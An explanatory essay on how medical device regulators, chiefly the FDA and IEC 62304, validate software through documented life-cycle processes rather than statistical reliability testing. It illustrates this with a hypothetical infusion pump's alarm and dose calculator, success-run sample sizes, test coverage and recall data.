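# Why medical device regulators do not rely on statistical reliability testing for software, and whether their reasons hold for AI

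## How device makers test reliability, and what a software failure is

Reliability testing means running a sample of products and inferring from the results, with a stated degree of confidence, how often the rest will fail. Medical device makers routinely use it for hardware. For software, the main US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the international standard IEC 62304 rely mainly on a planned and documented development process instead. The FDA set out its reasons in 2002, when programmers wrote device software line by line. Some devices now contain models that developers train on data, and it is not obvious that the same reasons apply to them.

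The FDA's guidance for makers, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), describes an infusion pump as a device that pumps fluids into a patient in a controlled manner. The pump in this example has an occlusion alarm and a dose calculator. An occlusion is a blockage in the line between the drug and the patient, caused by a kinked tube, for example, or a drug that forms solids inside the tubing. A sensor measures the pressure in the line, and the pump's program sounds the alarm when the pressure passes a threshold. The dose calculator is all software. A nurse enters the patient's weight, the prescribed dose and the drug's concentration, and the program works out the pumping rate. Either part can fail, and the pump problems most often reported to the FDA include software error messages, alarm failure, flat batteries, broken components, and delivery of too much or too little fluid.

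### The success-run test

To get evidence that the alarm hardware works, the maker can run a success-run test. The maker blocks the line on each of n pumps, waits for the alarm, and passes the design only if every alarm sounds. In a *Quality Digest* column, Jose (2023) lists this test among the most common ways to justify a sample size for pass-fail data.

The arithmetic takes a few lines. Let R be the reliability, meaning the probability that a pump from the production line sounds its alarm in the trial. One pump succeeds with probability R, two pumps both succeed with probability R × R, and n pumps all succeed with probability R^n. Now suppose the true reliability is no better than the level the maker hopes to demonstrate. A clean run would then be luck, and the maker wants luck of that kind to be rare, with a probability of at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. Setting the two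 equal gives

R^n = 1 − C

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For 95 percent confidence in 95 percent reliability, which engineers shorten to 95/95, n is ln(0.05) / ln(0.95), or 58.4, which rounds up to 59 pumps. For 95 percent confidence in 99 percent reliability, n is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 298.1, which rounds up to 299.

The confidence figure describes the test procedure. If the true reliability were 95 percent or lower, fewer than one in twenty of these 59-pump tests would end without a failure. People often read the figure as a 95 percent probability that the design is good enough, which is a stronger claim.

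The same formula appears in the ASTM's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021), a document from a body that publishes testing standards. ASTM also gives sample sizes for plans that tolerate a failure or two:

| Confidence and reliability | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% confidence, 90% reliability | 22 | 38 | 52 |
| 95% confidence, 95% reliability | 59 | 93 | 124 |
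| 95% confidence, 99% reliability | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99% confidence, 99% reliability | 459 | 662 | 838 |

The plan that allows no failures needs the fewest pumps, but a good design can easily fail it. A design with a true reliability of 99 percent has about a 55 percent chance of passing the 59-pump test, since 0.99^59 is roughly 0.55. ASTM warns that a product generally has to be much better than the requirement to have a reasonable chance of passing.

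Makers choose the reliability R and confidence C according to the harm a failure could do. Quality Magazine describes a scheme that grades harm from minor discomfort, through injuries that need medical treatment, to a threat to life, and the grade determines the sample size. According to Pharmaceutical Online (2016), a maker validating a manufacturing process to 95 percent confidence and 99 percent reliability must check 299 parts and find no failures.

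The FDA also asks for figures of this kind. *Technical Considerations for Demonstrating Reliability of Emergency-Use Injectors* (2020, still listed as a draft in March 2026) covers devices such as autoinjectors for severe allergic reactions. It defines reliability as a probability and recommends a specification of 99.999 percent successful injections, or one failure in 100,000, with 95 percent confidence. A plain success-run test at that level would use up about 300,000 injectors. The FDA describes another method, in which the maker builds a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failed injection back to individual parts. The maker then assigns a probability to each basic event in the tree and supports the total with tests on finished injectors. For infusion pumps, the FDA recommends that makers state a reliability specification and supply the analyses, test plans and reports that show the pump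 meets it, but it lets the maker choose the number.

### What the test assumes about pumps

Multiplying R by itself is valid only if one pump's success gives no information about the next pump's. ASTM's model assumes that every unit has the same probability of failing and that the units fail independently. If all 59 pumps have pressure sensors from one bad batch, they will tend to pass or fail together, and the maker has far fewer than 59 separate pieces of evidence.

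The sample must also come from the population that the claim is about. Fifty-nine hand-built prototypes may differ from the pumps that a production line makes, so the FDA asks pump makers to justify any use of prototypes in their tests. Testing new pumps on a clean bench is also a poor way to learn how pumps perform after two years on a ward. For injectors, the claim has to hold until the expiry date, so the FDA suggests that makers ship, age, shake and drop their samples, and expose them to extreme temperatures, before testing.

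Finally, the chance of failure has to stay constant from trial to trial. If the maker switches to a new sensor after the thirtieth pump, the first thirty passes came from a different product. Constancy matters even more when a maker tests fewer pumps for longer. In an ASTM example, a maker wants 95 percent confidence that a part fails no more than once in 40,000 cycles. The parts must then complete a total of about 119,829 cycles without a failure, which ten parts could do by running 11,983 cycles each. This method works only while the failure rate stays constant. Once parts begin to wear, a pump on its ten-thousandth cycle is more likely to fail than a new one, so extra cycles on an old pump can't replace cycles on a new one.

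Pumps off a production line fit these assumptions reasonably well because they differ from one another. ASTM describes a typical life in which the failure rate first falls, as units with substandard components or poor workmanship fail and drop out. The rate then stays roughly level for a long period, when failures come from outside events such as an electrical spike or a mechanical shock, and finally climbs as parts fatigue. Engineers call the graph of this pattern the bathtub curve, which ASTM describes as highly idealised. At every stage, some pumps fail while others keep working, and nobody can predict which. Sampling works well for this kind of variation because each pump is a separate draw from the same range of manufacturing and hospital conditions, so testing fifty-nine pumps provides information about the ten-thousandth.

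### Fifty-nine copies of one program

To run the same test on the dose calculator, the maker would install the program on 59 pumps, have each one calculate a pumping rate, and check the results.

Unlike the pumps, the copies of their software do not vary. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) points out that it is easy to make thousands of copies of a program that all work exactly as the original does. Suppose the programmer stored the patient's weight as a whole number of kilograms and dropped the decimals. All 59 copies would give the right rate for a 70 kg adult, but they would all treat a 2.6 kg newborn as weighing 2 kg and give a dose 23 percent too low. Barring a hardware fault in one of the pumps, the first result determines the other 58, so the trials are not independent, as R^n requires, and 59 passes on the same input count as only one trial.

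An engineer who still wants 59 trials has to vary something else, most obviously the input. One copy of the program could do 59 calculations, with weights, drugs and doses chosen at random to match what nurses enter in practice. A product's operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions it meets in use. The population now consists of uses instead of pumps, so R becomes the probability that the calculator gives the right answer in a randomly chosen use.

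One of the definitions of software reliability in the FDA's 1995 *Glossary of Computer System Software Development Terminology* is the probability that the software will not cause the system to fail over a given time and under given conditions. Under this definition, the probability depends on the inputs, because they determine whether the program runs into any faults it contains. The disagreement is about whether regulators should trust an estimate of this probability.

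### Faults and failures

The whole-kilogram error shows why engineers distinguish a fault from a failure, though the words are often interchangeable in ordinary speech. A fault is a defect in the software, whether or not anything ever triggers it. This one has been in the calculator since the programmer wrote the line. A failure is an occasion on which the device does not do what it should, such as when the pump underdoses the newborn. The FDA's glossary makes much the same distinction. It defines a fault as an incorrect step, process or data definition in a program, and a failure as an inability to perform a required function within specified limits. A patient of 70.4 kg also triggers the fault, but the resulting error is about half a percent, which is not a failure if the pump's specification allows it.

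Failures also differ in origin. A random failure happens at an unpredictable time because of wear, ageing or chance physical damage, as when the alarm's speaker burns out. (ASTM uses "random" more narrowly, for failures unrelated to age.) A systematic failure comes from a design or development fault and recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. For example, every pump will give a 2.6 kg newborn the wrong dose until somebody changes the program. Hardware can also fail systematically. If a designer puts the pressure sensor where it cannot detect a kink close to the patient, every pump of that design will miss that kink.

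The FDA tells pump makers to look for hazards of both kinds, and its example tables show that the same symptom at the bedside can have either origin. The hardware table lists a failed sensor as a cause of an alarm not sounding, the mechanical table lists a broken speaker, and the software table lists a wrongly set alarm threshold or priority.

Verification means checking that software meets its stated requirements. In the FDA's account, makers do this in each phase of development, through inspections and analyses of the code as well as testing. Validation means checking that the finished product meets user needs and its intended use. According to the FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (2005), this includes checking that the software operates properly in its real or simulated setting. The two checks can give different results, although many textbooks use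 the words interchangeably. If the dose calculator's written requirements called for weights in whole kilograms, the program would pass verification but fail validation when tried on a neonatal ward.

### The FDA, its guidance and the two standards

The FDA, the US agency that oversees medical devices, reviews many of them before they can go on sale. Much of what it has written about software is guidance, which sets out the agency's current thinking and does not bind the agency or the public. A maker may take a different approach if it satisfies the law. The FDA explains that it uses "should" in guidance for what it recommends but does not require.

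The binding rules are in statutes and regulations. The regulation for quality systems is part 820 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the FDA rewrote in its *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024). Since February 2, 2026, part 820 has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management at device makers. The standard's definitions now generally apply, according to the current text on eCFR, the government's online edition of the code. The FDA has added a notice to the 2002 software guidance, which predates the change, encouraging makers to check the current regulation.

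IEC 62304, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers only medical device software. It lists what a maker should plan, carry out and document, from requirements to maintenance after release. ISO 14971, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers risk management for the whole device. The FDA recognises both and encourages makers to use recognised standards, though it notes in its pump guidance that mentioning a standard does not make compliance compulsory.

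ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the severity of a harm and the probability that it occurs. An occlusion alarm may be equally likely to fail to sound whether the pump is delivering saline or a drug that keeps up the patient's blood pressure, but the risk is far greater with the drug. When the FDA chose its target for injectors, it drew on the standard's example bands for probability. Events at around 1 in 10,000 count as probable, those between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 as remote, and anything rarer as improbable. A maker can estimate which band a speaker burnout falls into by testing speakers. Testing more pumps would not help with the whole-kilogram fault, so the maker has to find its probability some other way or manage without it.

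## What the FDA's software validation guidance says about testing

The FDA issued *General Principles of Software Validation* on January 11, 2002, four and a half years after a first draft. The guidance covers software inside a device, software that is itself a device, and software used in a maker's factory or to keep its quality records. It explains how a maker can comply with the quality system regulation. The FDA deals elsewhere with the documents a maker submits before a product goes on sale. The agency wrote that many parts of the software industry had already validated software the way the guidance recommends for well over 20 years.

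"Confidence" has a looser meaning in this guidance than in a success-run test, where the 95 percent in a 59-pump test is a calculated property of the test procedure. The FDA describes software validation as largely a matter of developing a "level of confidence" that the device meets its requirements and its users' expectations. It admits that a developer cannot test forever and that it is hard to know how much evidence is enough. Makers build confidence from several measures, such as the number of defects they find in specification documents, estimates of the defects that remain, and the share of the program that their tests have exercised. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more confidence they need. The FDA gives no formula for combining these measures into a percentage, so the level of confidence is a judgement about the evidence as a whole.

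### Nine differences from hardware

The FDA lists nine ways software differs from hardware and concludes that software engineering needs even more managerial scrutiny and control than hardware engineering. The list doesn't mention sampling or probability, but some of the differences affect whether a statistical test would work. Others matter only for managing the project.

The difference between software and hardware that matters most for statistics is where problems come from. The FDA traces the vast majority of software problems to errors in design and development, since manufacturing software only means copying it. This rules out testing a sample of copies, as the example of the dose calculator on 59 pumps showed, but it leaves open testing a sample of the software's uses.

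Branching makes software harder to test by sampling its uses. A program branches when it runs different commands for different inputs. A dose calculator might have one routine for adults and another for infants. According to the FDA, branching is a major reason why even short programs can be hard to understand fully, and it can hide a defect until long after the product reaches the market. A random sample of uses can miss a rare branch. If one use in 10,000 takes the branch, 1,000 random uses have about a 90 percent chance of missing it, since 0.9999^1000 is roughly 0.90. Hardware meets rare conditions too, but engineers can often predict how it will behave in them from tests under similar conditions. A pump casing that survives a one-metre drop will very probably survive a drop of half a metre. Software is harder to predict in this way because a small change in input can lead to a different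 branch. A dose calculator that is correct for a patient weighing 10.0 kg may take another branch at 9.9 kg and give the wrong dose.

The FDA also points out that software is not physical and does not wear out, and that it may even improve with age as programmers find and remove defects. The absence of wear removes one difficulty with reliability statistics, though it can look like an objection to them. When a maker tests a few mechanical parts for many cycles, the arithmetic holds only until the parts begin to wear. An unchanged program's chance of failing on the next use stays the same as long as nurses keep entering the same mix of patients and drugs.

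In practice, programmers change software often. The FDA warns that a seemingly insignificant change can cause very significant problems elsewhere in a program, and by its figures, changes made after release caused most software recalls in the 1990s. It therefore tells makers to re-establish that the software is valid after every change, however small. They should analyse how far the effects could reach, then carry out regression testing, which means rerunning tests the program has already passed and comparing the new results with the old ones. Changes also limit how far a statistical result applies. If version 1.0 of the dose calculator gets 299 randomly chosen calculations right, that supports a claim only about version 1.0. To make the same claim about version 1.1, the maker needs either a new run or a good argument that the change could not have affected the calculations.

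Another difference is that software, unlike some hardware, fails without warning. A worn motor may grow noisy before it stops, so a hospital technician can replace it in time. Such warning is important for maintenance but hardly matters for a success-run test, which records only whether each trial passed.

The remaining differences concern management, except for a warning about the limits of testing, which the FDA develops later. The FDA holds that software needs more tightly controlled engineering than hardware, because problems missed early are hard to detect later. Managers may think it needs less because software is quick and easy to change. Accurate documentation is essential because programmers change jobs often, and the person who updates a program may never have met the person who wrote it. Ready-made software components were also less standardised than hardware parts in 2002, so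 makers had to take care when fitting them together. These are good reasons for plans, reviews and records, but they don't count for or against estimating a failure probability.

### Why testing alone is not enough

The FDA says that quality assurance should focus on keeping defects out of software, and that developers should not try to "test quality into" the code after writing it. It considers testing necessary, but "in most cases" not sufficient by itself to establish that software is fit for its intended use. It says developers should combine methods that prevent errors with methods that detect them. The agency does not prescribe the combination, which depends on the application, project size, programming language and risk, among other things.

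One reason, according to the FDA, is that developers cannot test every possible input or every path through the code, except in the simplest programs. Suppose the dose calculator accepts weights from 0.5 to 200 kg in steps of 0.1 kg, along with 1,000 possible doses and 1,000 possible drug concentrations. That makes about two billion combinations, and a computer checking 1,000 a second could test them all in about 23 days. But suppose the result can also depend on the last ten keys the nurse pressed on a twelve-key pad, perhaps because the program mishandles a correction. There are about 62 billion such sequences, and testing each one with every combination of weight, dose and concentration would take the same computer about four billion years.

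Each test also needs a correct answer to compare with the program's output. The FDA calls this expected result an essential element of a test case and says it should come from a specification written beforehand. It also says the real effort of testing is in defining what to test. A vague specification therefore weakens every test based on it, whether an engineer chose the inputs or a computer drew them at random.

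Testing is always incomplete, and the FDA says that when it finds no errors, developers should not conclude that the software has none, because "it may mean the testing was superficial". This is sound advice about whether software has faults, but a success-run test is about how often it fails. Suppose that one use of the dose calculator in 1,000 involves a baby small enough for the missing decimals to cause a dangerous underdose, and that the program is otherwise correct. A test of 59 randomly chosen uses has about a 94 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. If it did find nothing, the maker would be wrong to conclude that the program had no faults, but right to conclude that it succeeds in at least 95 percent of uses, since the true figure is 99.9 percent. Even that correct conclusion may be of little use, because one dangerous dose in 1,000 could be far too many.

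The pass rate of ordinary developer tests is also not an estimate of reliability, because developers choose these tests to find errors. In its principles of testing, the FDA judges a test case by how likely it is to reveal an error, counts a test as a success when it finds one, and warns that trying only the usual case is not enough. A tester who follows these principles will try the smallest newborn, a weight of zero and the largest number that the weight field accepts. Such tests would probably catch the whole-kilogram fault, which 59 random uses would probably miss. But nurses seldom enter such extreme values, so a program that failed a tenth of these tests might fail far less than a tenth of the time on a ward.

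### Coverage, reliability and random tests

If a developer cannot test everything, something else has to determine when to stop. For tests based on the code, the FDA describes several measures of coverage, meaning how much of the program's structure the tests have exercised:

| Coverage measure | What the tests must do | The FDA's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Run every statement at least once | Insufficient to provide confidence in how the product behaves |
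| Decision, or branch | Produce every outcome of every decision | A minimum for most products, but not enough alone for high-integrity uses |
| Path | Follow every feasible route through a section of the program | Generally not achievable, because there are too many routes |

For a routine with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions in a row, two tests can achieve full decision coverage, one that takes the "yes" side every time and one that takes the "no" side. Full path coverage needs 2^20 tests, or 1,048,576. The FDA recommends more coverage for software that poses more risk, and sets no single level for all devices.

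Developers also design functional tests, which are based on what the product is supposed to do and require no knowledge of the code. The FDA lists four kinds, in order of generally increasing effort: tests with usual inputs, tests with inputs chosen to force the program to produce each of its outputs, tests with unexpected or invalid inputs, and tests with combinations of inputs. The agency warns that even a complete set of these tests can miss a problem, because some code may not run even when every function is tested. Nor can developers be sure that every necessary function is present just because their tests have run all of the code.

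The FDA then acknowledges that it is difficult to link the point at which developers stop structural and functional testing to a product's reliability. In the dose calculator, for example, a single calculation for a 70 kg adult runs the line that drops the decimals and still gives the correct answer. The maker can record that line as covered, and could reach full statement coverage of the program, without learning how often the pump will underdose a newborn. Coverage depends on which lines the tests have run, but reliability also depends on which inputs make a faulty line cause a failure and how often those inputs occur.

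As a remedy, the FDA offers "advanced software testing methods, such as statistical testing", which can provide further assurance that a product is dependable. It describes statistical testing as using test data that a computer generates at random from distributions based on an operational profile. If 3 percent of real dose calculations are for newborns, for example, about 3 percent of the generated ones should be too. The FDA expects the method to produce large amounts of test data, achieve high structural coverage, and be more likely to encounter rare conditions that neither the designers nor the testers anticipated.

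The FDA says statistical testing requires a stable product, so developers should complete structural and functional testing first. This order also makes sense statistically. If the program still has many faults, random tests will keep finding them, and each time programmers correct one, they will produce a new version with no test history.

The guidance's passage on statistical testing is brief and does not explain how to turn the results into a failure probability. It gives no sample size, confidence level or acceptable failure rate, and most of the benefits it describes have to do with finding faults. It also allows profiles of hazardous or malicious use, which are useful for finding dangerous faults. But a failure rate measured on mostly hazardous inputs is not the rate a hospital would see, unless the maker reweights the results to match normal use. Statistical testing is also missing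 from the FDA's list of typical testing tasks, which runs from test planning to a final report, so a maker could complete the whole list without drawing any inputs at random.

Other parts of the guidance suggest that the FDA thought makers could measure software reliability. The agency includes reliability among the typical performance requirements in a software specification, and says that all requirements should be expressed in measurable or objectively verifiable terms. It lists "reliability measurements" among the subjects of system-level testing, when developers test the complete product. It also says that makers should run the software at a user's site long enough to encounter a wide range of conditions, and should record proper performance as well as failures. A maker could calculate a failure rate from those records, although the FDA does not ask for one.

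According to these passages, testing alone is not sufficient in most cases, and this applies to random tests as much as to any others. The 2002 guidance rules out using a statistical result as a substitute for the rest of the evidence. A maker might run 300,000 random dose calculations without a failure, but it could not complete validation if it had never written down what the calculator was supposed to do, because the FDA says that validation requires an established specification of the software's requirements. The 2002 guidance does not forbid statistical methods or call a software failure probability meaningless. The better-known statement that traditional statistical methods cannot determine the probability of a software failure comes from the FDA's 2005 guidance on premarket submissions.

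### The guidance since 2002

The 2002 guidance is still in force for device software. In *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2022 (FY2022)*, the FDA's device centre included it in a review of guidance documents that were 10, 20, 30 or 40 years old, and invited comments on whether to revise or withdraw them. So far the FDA has replaced only section 6, which covered software that device makers use in production and in their quality systems.

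The replacement went through three versions. The FDA announced a draft on September 13, 2022, and issued the first final version, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* (2025), on September 24, 2025. Craven (2025), in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance*, reported that the agency had added definitions and examples but had not taken up requests to align the text more closely with similar guidance. On February 3, 2026, the agency replaced the 2025 version with the current one, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026).

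The current version does not cover the verification or validation of device software, for which the FDA refers readers to the 2002 guidance. An infusion pump maker therefore needs the 2002 guidance for the dose calculator and the 2026 guidance for the factory program that decides whether each finished pump passes inspection.

For factory software of this kind, the FDA repeats that testing alone is often insufficient, and tells makers to match their effort to the consequences of a failure. Its example is a system that automatically orders and delivers manufacturing materials. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, a mix-up should not reach a patient, and the maker can do less to validate the system. If the software also checks them, the process risk is high. The FDA tells makers to consider failures that are "reasonably foreseeable (as opposed to likely)", such as a power cut,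 which may be improbable on any given day but could well happen during the life of the system. The agency also accepts unscripted tests, including exploratory ones that testers devise as they go. It does not discuss random sampling from an operational profile.

The old section 6 also covered software that a maker buys from a supplier who will not disclose how it was developed. In 2002 the FDA told the maker to do enough "black box" testing, which checks a program's behavior without examining its code, to show that the software met the maker's needs. It warned that for many applications this testing would not be enough, and the maker might have to choose a different product. The new guidance recommends that makers assess the supplier according to risk, for example through audits, certifications or a review of its development practices. For some lower-risk functions, the supplier's existing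 work may provide all the assurance the maker needs.

The regulation behind the 2002 guidance has also changed. The FDA based its advice on the 1996 quality system regulation and cited sections of it throughout, including 820.30(g) on validating device software and 820.70(i) on production software. According to the FDA, the version in force since February 2, 2026, now called the Quality Management System Regulation, drops most of the old requirements, including section 820.70. The duty to validate production software now comes from the 2016 edition of ISO 13485. The FDA also began using an updated inspection process the day the rule took effect, according to its *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*.

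The notice about the new rule on the cover of the 2002 guidance does not withdraw any of the advice on testing. In the notice, the FDA judges the requirements of ISO 13485, taken as a whole, to be substantially similar to the old ones. The new rule makes many of the guidance's legal citations out of date, but the passages on exhaustive testing, coverage and statistical testing have not changed since 2002.

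## How the life cycle process builds confidence, and how well it works

IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to carry out and document specified work rather than demonstrate a reliability figure. The IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the edition now in use, divides this work into development, maintenance, risk management, configuration management and problem resolution. It treats maintenance as being as important as development because many incidents in the field result from servicing and unsuitable updates. Manufacturers may choose the order of the work and the format of the documents. Assessors judge compliance by inspecting the documents and the work they record.

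None of this yields a failure probability. The process is meant to check for each kind of fault at several points, using a different method each time. Recalled devices provide real examples of these faults. In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology sorted 342 software failures behind recalls between 1983 and 1997 by type of fault.

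Suppose, for example, that the pump's occlusion alarm must sound within 60 seconds of a complete blockage while the pump delivers 60 ml an hour. At that rate the pump pushes 1 ml a minute into the blocked line. If the tubing stretches to hold another 0.8 ml before the pressure reaches the alarm threshold, 48 seconds pass before the software can detect the blockage. That leaves 12 seconds, of which the designers allow the software 5.

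### One requirement from plan to release

The first record is the software development plan, which lists the tasks, the methods, the people responsible and the criteria for accepting the results. Reviewers may notice that the plan omits a task, such as testing the alarm at low flow rates, though they can't find faults in code that nobody has written yet. OpenRegulatory's *IEC 62304:2006 Mapping of Requirements to Documents*, which matches the standard's clauses to typical records, shows that makers must also plan how to avoid common defects in all but the least risky software. One example is a timer that counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number. It returns to zero after 49.7 days, so an alarm that relies on it could fail in a pump that has run that long without a restart.

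Next, the developers write the software requirements. One might be that the software will sound the alarm within 5 seconds of the pressure reaching 500 mmHg. Reviewers look for requirements that are missing, vague or impossible to test. A reviewer might point out that in a slower infusion, at 6 ml an hour, the same line takes 8 minutes to reach 500 mmHg, which could be too long for a patient who depends on the drug. Testing the 5-second requirement would not expose this problem, because the software would still meet it. The designers would have to lower the threshold at low flow rates or find another way to detect a blockage. In some of the recalls that Wallace and Kuhn studied, the makers had never specified what the software should do in exceptional conditions.

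The architecture divides the program into parts and describes how they communicate. In this pump, a pressure monitor reads the sensor and an alarm manager controls the speaker and the screen. Diagrams and interface descriptions record the architecture, and reviewers use them to look for parts that don't fit together. If the monitor reports pressure in kilopascals but the alarm manager treats the number as mmHg, the alarm stays silent when the line reaches the 500 mmHg threshold, because the monitor reports about 67. For the most dangerous software, the maker must also decide which parts to keep separate. For example, a wireless connection that can use up the processor's time should not be able to delay the alarm.

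In the detailed design, the developers describe each unit, meaning a part they will not divide further. The standard requires "enough detail to allow correct implementation", as quoted by LDRA (2023), which sells software testing tools. This requirement too applies only to the most dangerous software. The alarm's designers might decide to read the sensor once a second and sound the alarm after three high readings in a row, so that a patient who briefly lies on the tube doesn't set it off. A reviewer can check the timing from the design record. Pressure may cross the threshold just after one reading, so the third high reading can come up to 3 seconds later, which leaves 2 of the 5 seconds allowed for the alarm manager and the speaker. The reviewer could also see that a design needing six readings would break the 5-second limit.

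Then a programmer writes the code, and colleagues inspect it and test each unit. The records are the code, the review notes and the unit test results. These checks should catch slips within a unit, such as a counter that starts at the wrong value or a "greater than" sign where the design calls for "greater than or equal to". The FDA calls code inspection a very effective way to find errors before anyone runs the program. It also recommends that someone other than the author do the checking where possible.

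During integration, the developers combine the units and test how they exchange data. If nobody caught the mix-up between kilopascals and mmHg on paper, it should appear here, when the monitor sends a real value and the alarm manager does nothing. Integration tests can also expose timing faults, such as a screen update that delays the pressure reading.

In the system test, the developers check the complete software against its requirements. A tester clamps the line of a working pump, starts a timer, and records the expected result, the observed result and whether the pump passed. The tester repeats this with the pump under heavy load and after days of continuous use. This test should catch faults that appear only when everything runs together, as well as functions that the developers forgot to build.

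Before release, the maker confirms that the checks are complete, records the exact version and how the developers produced it, and archives a copy. These steps guard against shipping a version that nobody tested. The maker also lists the faults it knows about and, for riskier software, evaluates them. A release can therefore contain known faults, such as a misspelt message on the alarm that the maker could reasonably decide to correct later.

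All of these records help only if people can connect them, which is the purpose of traceability. A trace for the alarm might look like this:

| Level | What the record contains | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A blockage goes unnoticed and the patient gets no drug | Risk analysis |
| Pump requirement | Alarm within 60 seconds of a full blockage at 60 ml an hour | Timed test on a finished pump |
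| Software requirement | Alarm within 5 seconds of the pressure reaching 500 mmHg | Software system test |
| Architecture | The pressure monitor reports to the alarm manager in mmHg | Integration test |
| Detailed design and code | Three high readings in a row, one second apart | Code inspection and unit tests |

A reviewer can read down the table to find a hazard with no requirement or a requirement with no test, and read up from the code to find commands that no requirement calls for. The FDA recommends tracing in both directions. In its 2023 guidance on premarket submissions, the FDA also warns that design records written long after the work could raise doubts about whether the developer had control of it.

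### Changes after release

Once hospitals have the pump, the maker collects their feedback and writes a problem report for each complaint that may involve the software. It then investigates the cause, decides whether the problem affects safety, tells the people who need to know, and requests a change if the software needs one. The maker also searches the reports for trends, because six late alarms at low flow rates suggest a fault in the requirements, while a single late alarm could have many causes. The FDA complains that developers too often correct a fault without finding out what in their process let it through, and then repeat the mistake.

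Configuration management tracks which versions of the documents, programs and tests belong together. Wallace and Kuhn list a recall problem in which a maker based a software revision on the wrong master copy, and another in which an upgrade brought back a defect from at least two versions earlier. A good record of versions and approved changes should prevent both.

Suppose version 1.1 of the pump's software reads the sensor every 2 seconds instead of every second, to save battery power. Three readings in a row can now take up to 6 seconds, which breaks the 5-second requirement. The programmer who made the change may know nothing about alarms, but a reviewer who follows the trace from the reading interval will reach that requirement and know to rerun the timed alarm test. If the maker didn't keep the old tests and their results, it has to recreate them, which the FDA warns can add significantly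 to the cost of revalidation.

### Why a few tests can stand for many

Developers cannot try every input, so they need an argument for inferring from the tests they ran how the software will behave on other inputs. Coverage measures supply part of this argument, because a command that no test has run could do anything. The alarm's counter illustrates how much coverage can establish. Each second, the code reads the pressure. If the reading is high, the code adds one to a count, and if the count has reached three, it sounds the alarm. Suppose the programmer forgot to set the count back to zero after a normal reading.

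Three high readings in a row run every statement in this code, and the alarm sounds as it should. Branch coverage also requires a normal reading, so the tester tries one normal reading followed by three high ones. The tests have now covered both outcomes of every decision, and the software passes again. The fault appears only with a sequence such as high, normal, high, high, when the alarm sounds after two high readings in a row instead of three. A tester who worked only from the coverage figure would have stopped at 100 percent without trying that sequence, but one working from the requirement might well try it to check that the readings must be "in a row".

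If the alarm depends on both high pressure and a running motor, a tester can achieve branch coverage without ever stopping the motor. Condition coverage, a stricter measure that the FDA also describes, requires each condition to be true in some test and false in another. Multi-condition coverage requires every combination of conditions, which means four combinations for two conditions and 1,024 for ten. None of these measures can detect a command that the programmer left out, such as the missing reset.

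Testers also divide the inputs into equivalence classes, groups of inputs that the program should treat the same way. The pressure reading might have four classes: normal values from 0 to 499 mmHg, high values from 500 to 1,500, values below 0, and values above 1,500. The last two are impossible and mean the sensor has broken. The tester picks one value from each class, so four tests stand in for thousands of possible readings.

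The argument for one test per class is based on how the program works. If the code runs the same commands on 200 mmHg as on 300, and does nothing that depends on the exact value, then a fault that affects one will affect the other, so a second test from the class would add almost nothing. Random testing needs many draws to provide any evidence about a rare failure.

Programmers often make mistakes at the edge of a class, so testers add boundary values. For the alarm, these include 499 and 500. If the programmer wrote "greater than 500" instead of "500 or greater", only a test at exactly 500 would expose the fault. Wallace and Kuhn list mishandled boundary conditions among both the calculation faults and the logic faults in the recalls they studied.

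This method can miss faults because testers usually derive the classes from the specification, and the code may divide the inputs differently. For the dose calculator that drops decimals, a tester might treat all weights from 0.5 to 200 kg as one class and try 70 kg, which gives the right dose. Testing the boundary value of 0.5 kg would reveal the fault, because the program would store it as zero. But if the calculator's lowest permitted weight were 1 kg, the tests at 1, 70 and 200 kg would all pass, and newborns would still get the wrong dose. Someone reading the code could spot the whole-number variable at once. The FDA concedes that choosing classes, boundaries and special cases does not guarantee that testers have found the most appropriate tests. The approach also assumes that people can work out which inputs the program treats alike, an assumption that does not hold for trained models.

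Some faults cause a failure only when several conditions hold at once, and Wallace and Kuhn looked at how many conditions a failure usually needs. Of the 342 failures they studied, 109 had reports detailed enough to show the trigger. Some needed one condition, such as a device being used with old electrodes. Others needed two, such as a ventilator that could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Only three of the 109 needed more than two conditions, and the most complicated needed four: the patient had received a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's clock, and the battery had been charged.

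This suggests a way to test combinations with relatively few tests. A device with 20 inputs and 10 settings for each has 10^20 possible combinations, far too many to test. But any two inputs have only 100 combinations of settings, and a single test covers one combination for each of the 190 pairs of inputs. Wallace and Kuhn cite a method that covers every pair of settings with 180 tests. By their account, tests of this kind could have exposed nearly all of the 109 faults.

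There are reasons to be cautious about this finding. A simple trigger is easier to describe than a complicated one, so the 109 detailed reports may not represent the other 233, many of which gave the cause only as a software error. Faults that take five or six conditions to trigger may also have stayed hidden, or the makers may have been unable to reproduce them. None of the failures in the study caused a death or serious injury, and failures that do may be different.

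### What recalls show about the process

If simple tests could have caught most of these faults, the makers either did not run the tests or ran them badly. Wallace and Kuhn could not tell which methods the makers had used, so their data cannot show whether the process failed or the makers did not follow it. In a few cases, though, the recall reports mention that the maker had skipped regression tests or had never validated a change.

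The FDA analyzed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them, or 7.7 percent, to software. It traced 192 of those 242 to defects that makers introduced when they changed the software after its first release. These figures particularly support the part of the life cycle process that deals with changes.

Wallace and Kuhn put only 6 percent of the faults under "change impact", compared with 43 percent under logic and 24 percent under calculation. This does not contradict the FDA's finding, because they classified faults by kind, whereas the FDA looked at when the fault entered the software. When a maker's revision introduced an error into a counting routine, for example, they classed it as a calculation fault. They also warn that some of the logic faults may have begun as gaps in the requirements, which the recall reports were too brief to show.

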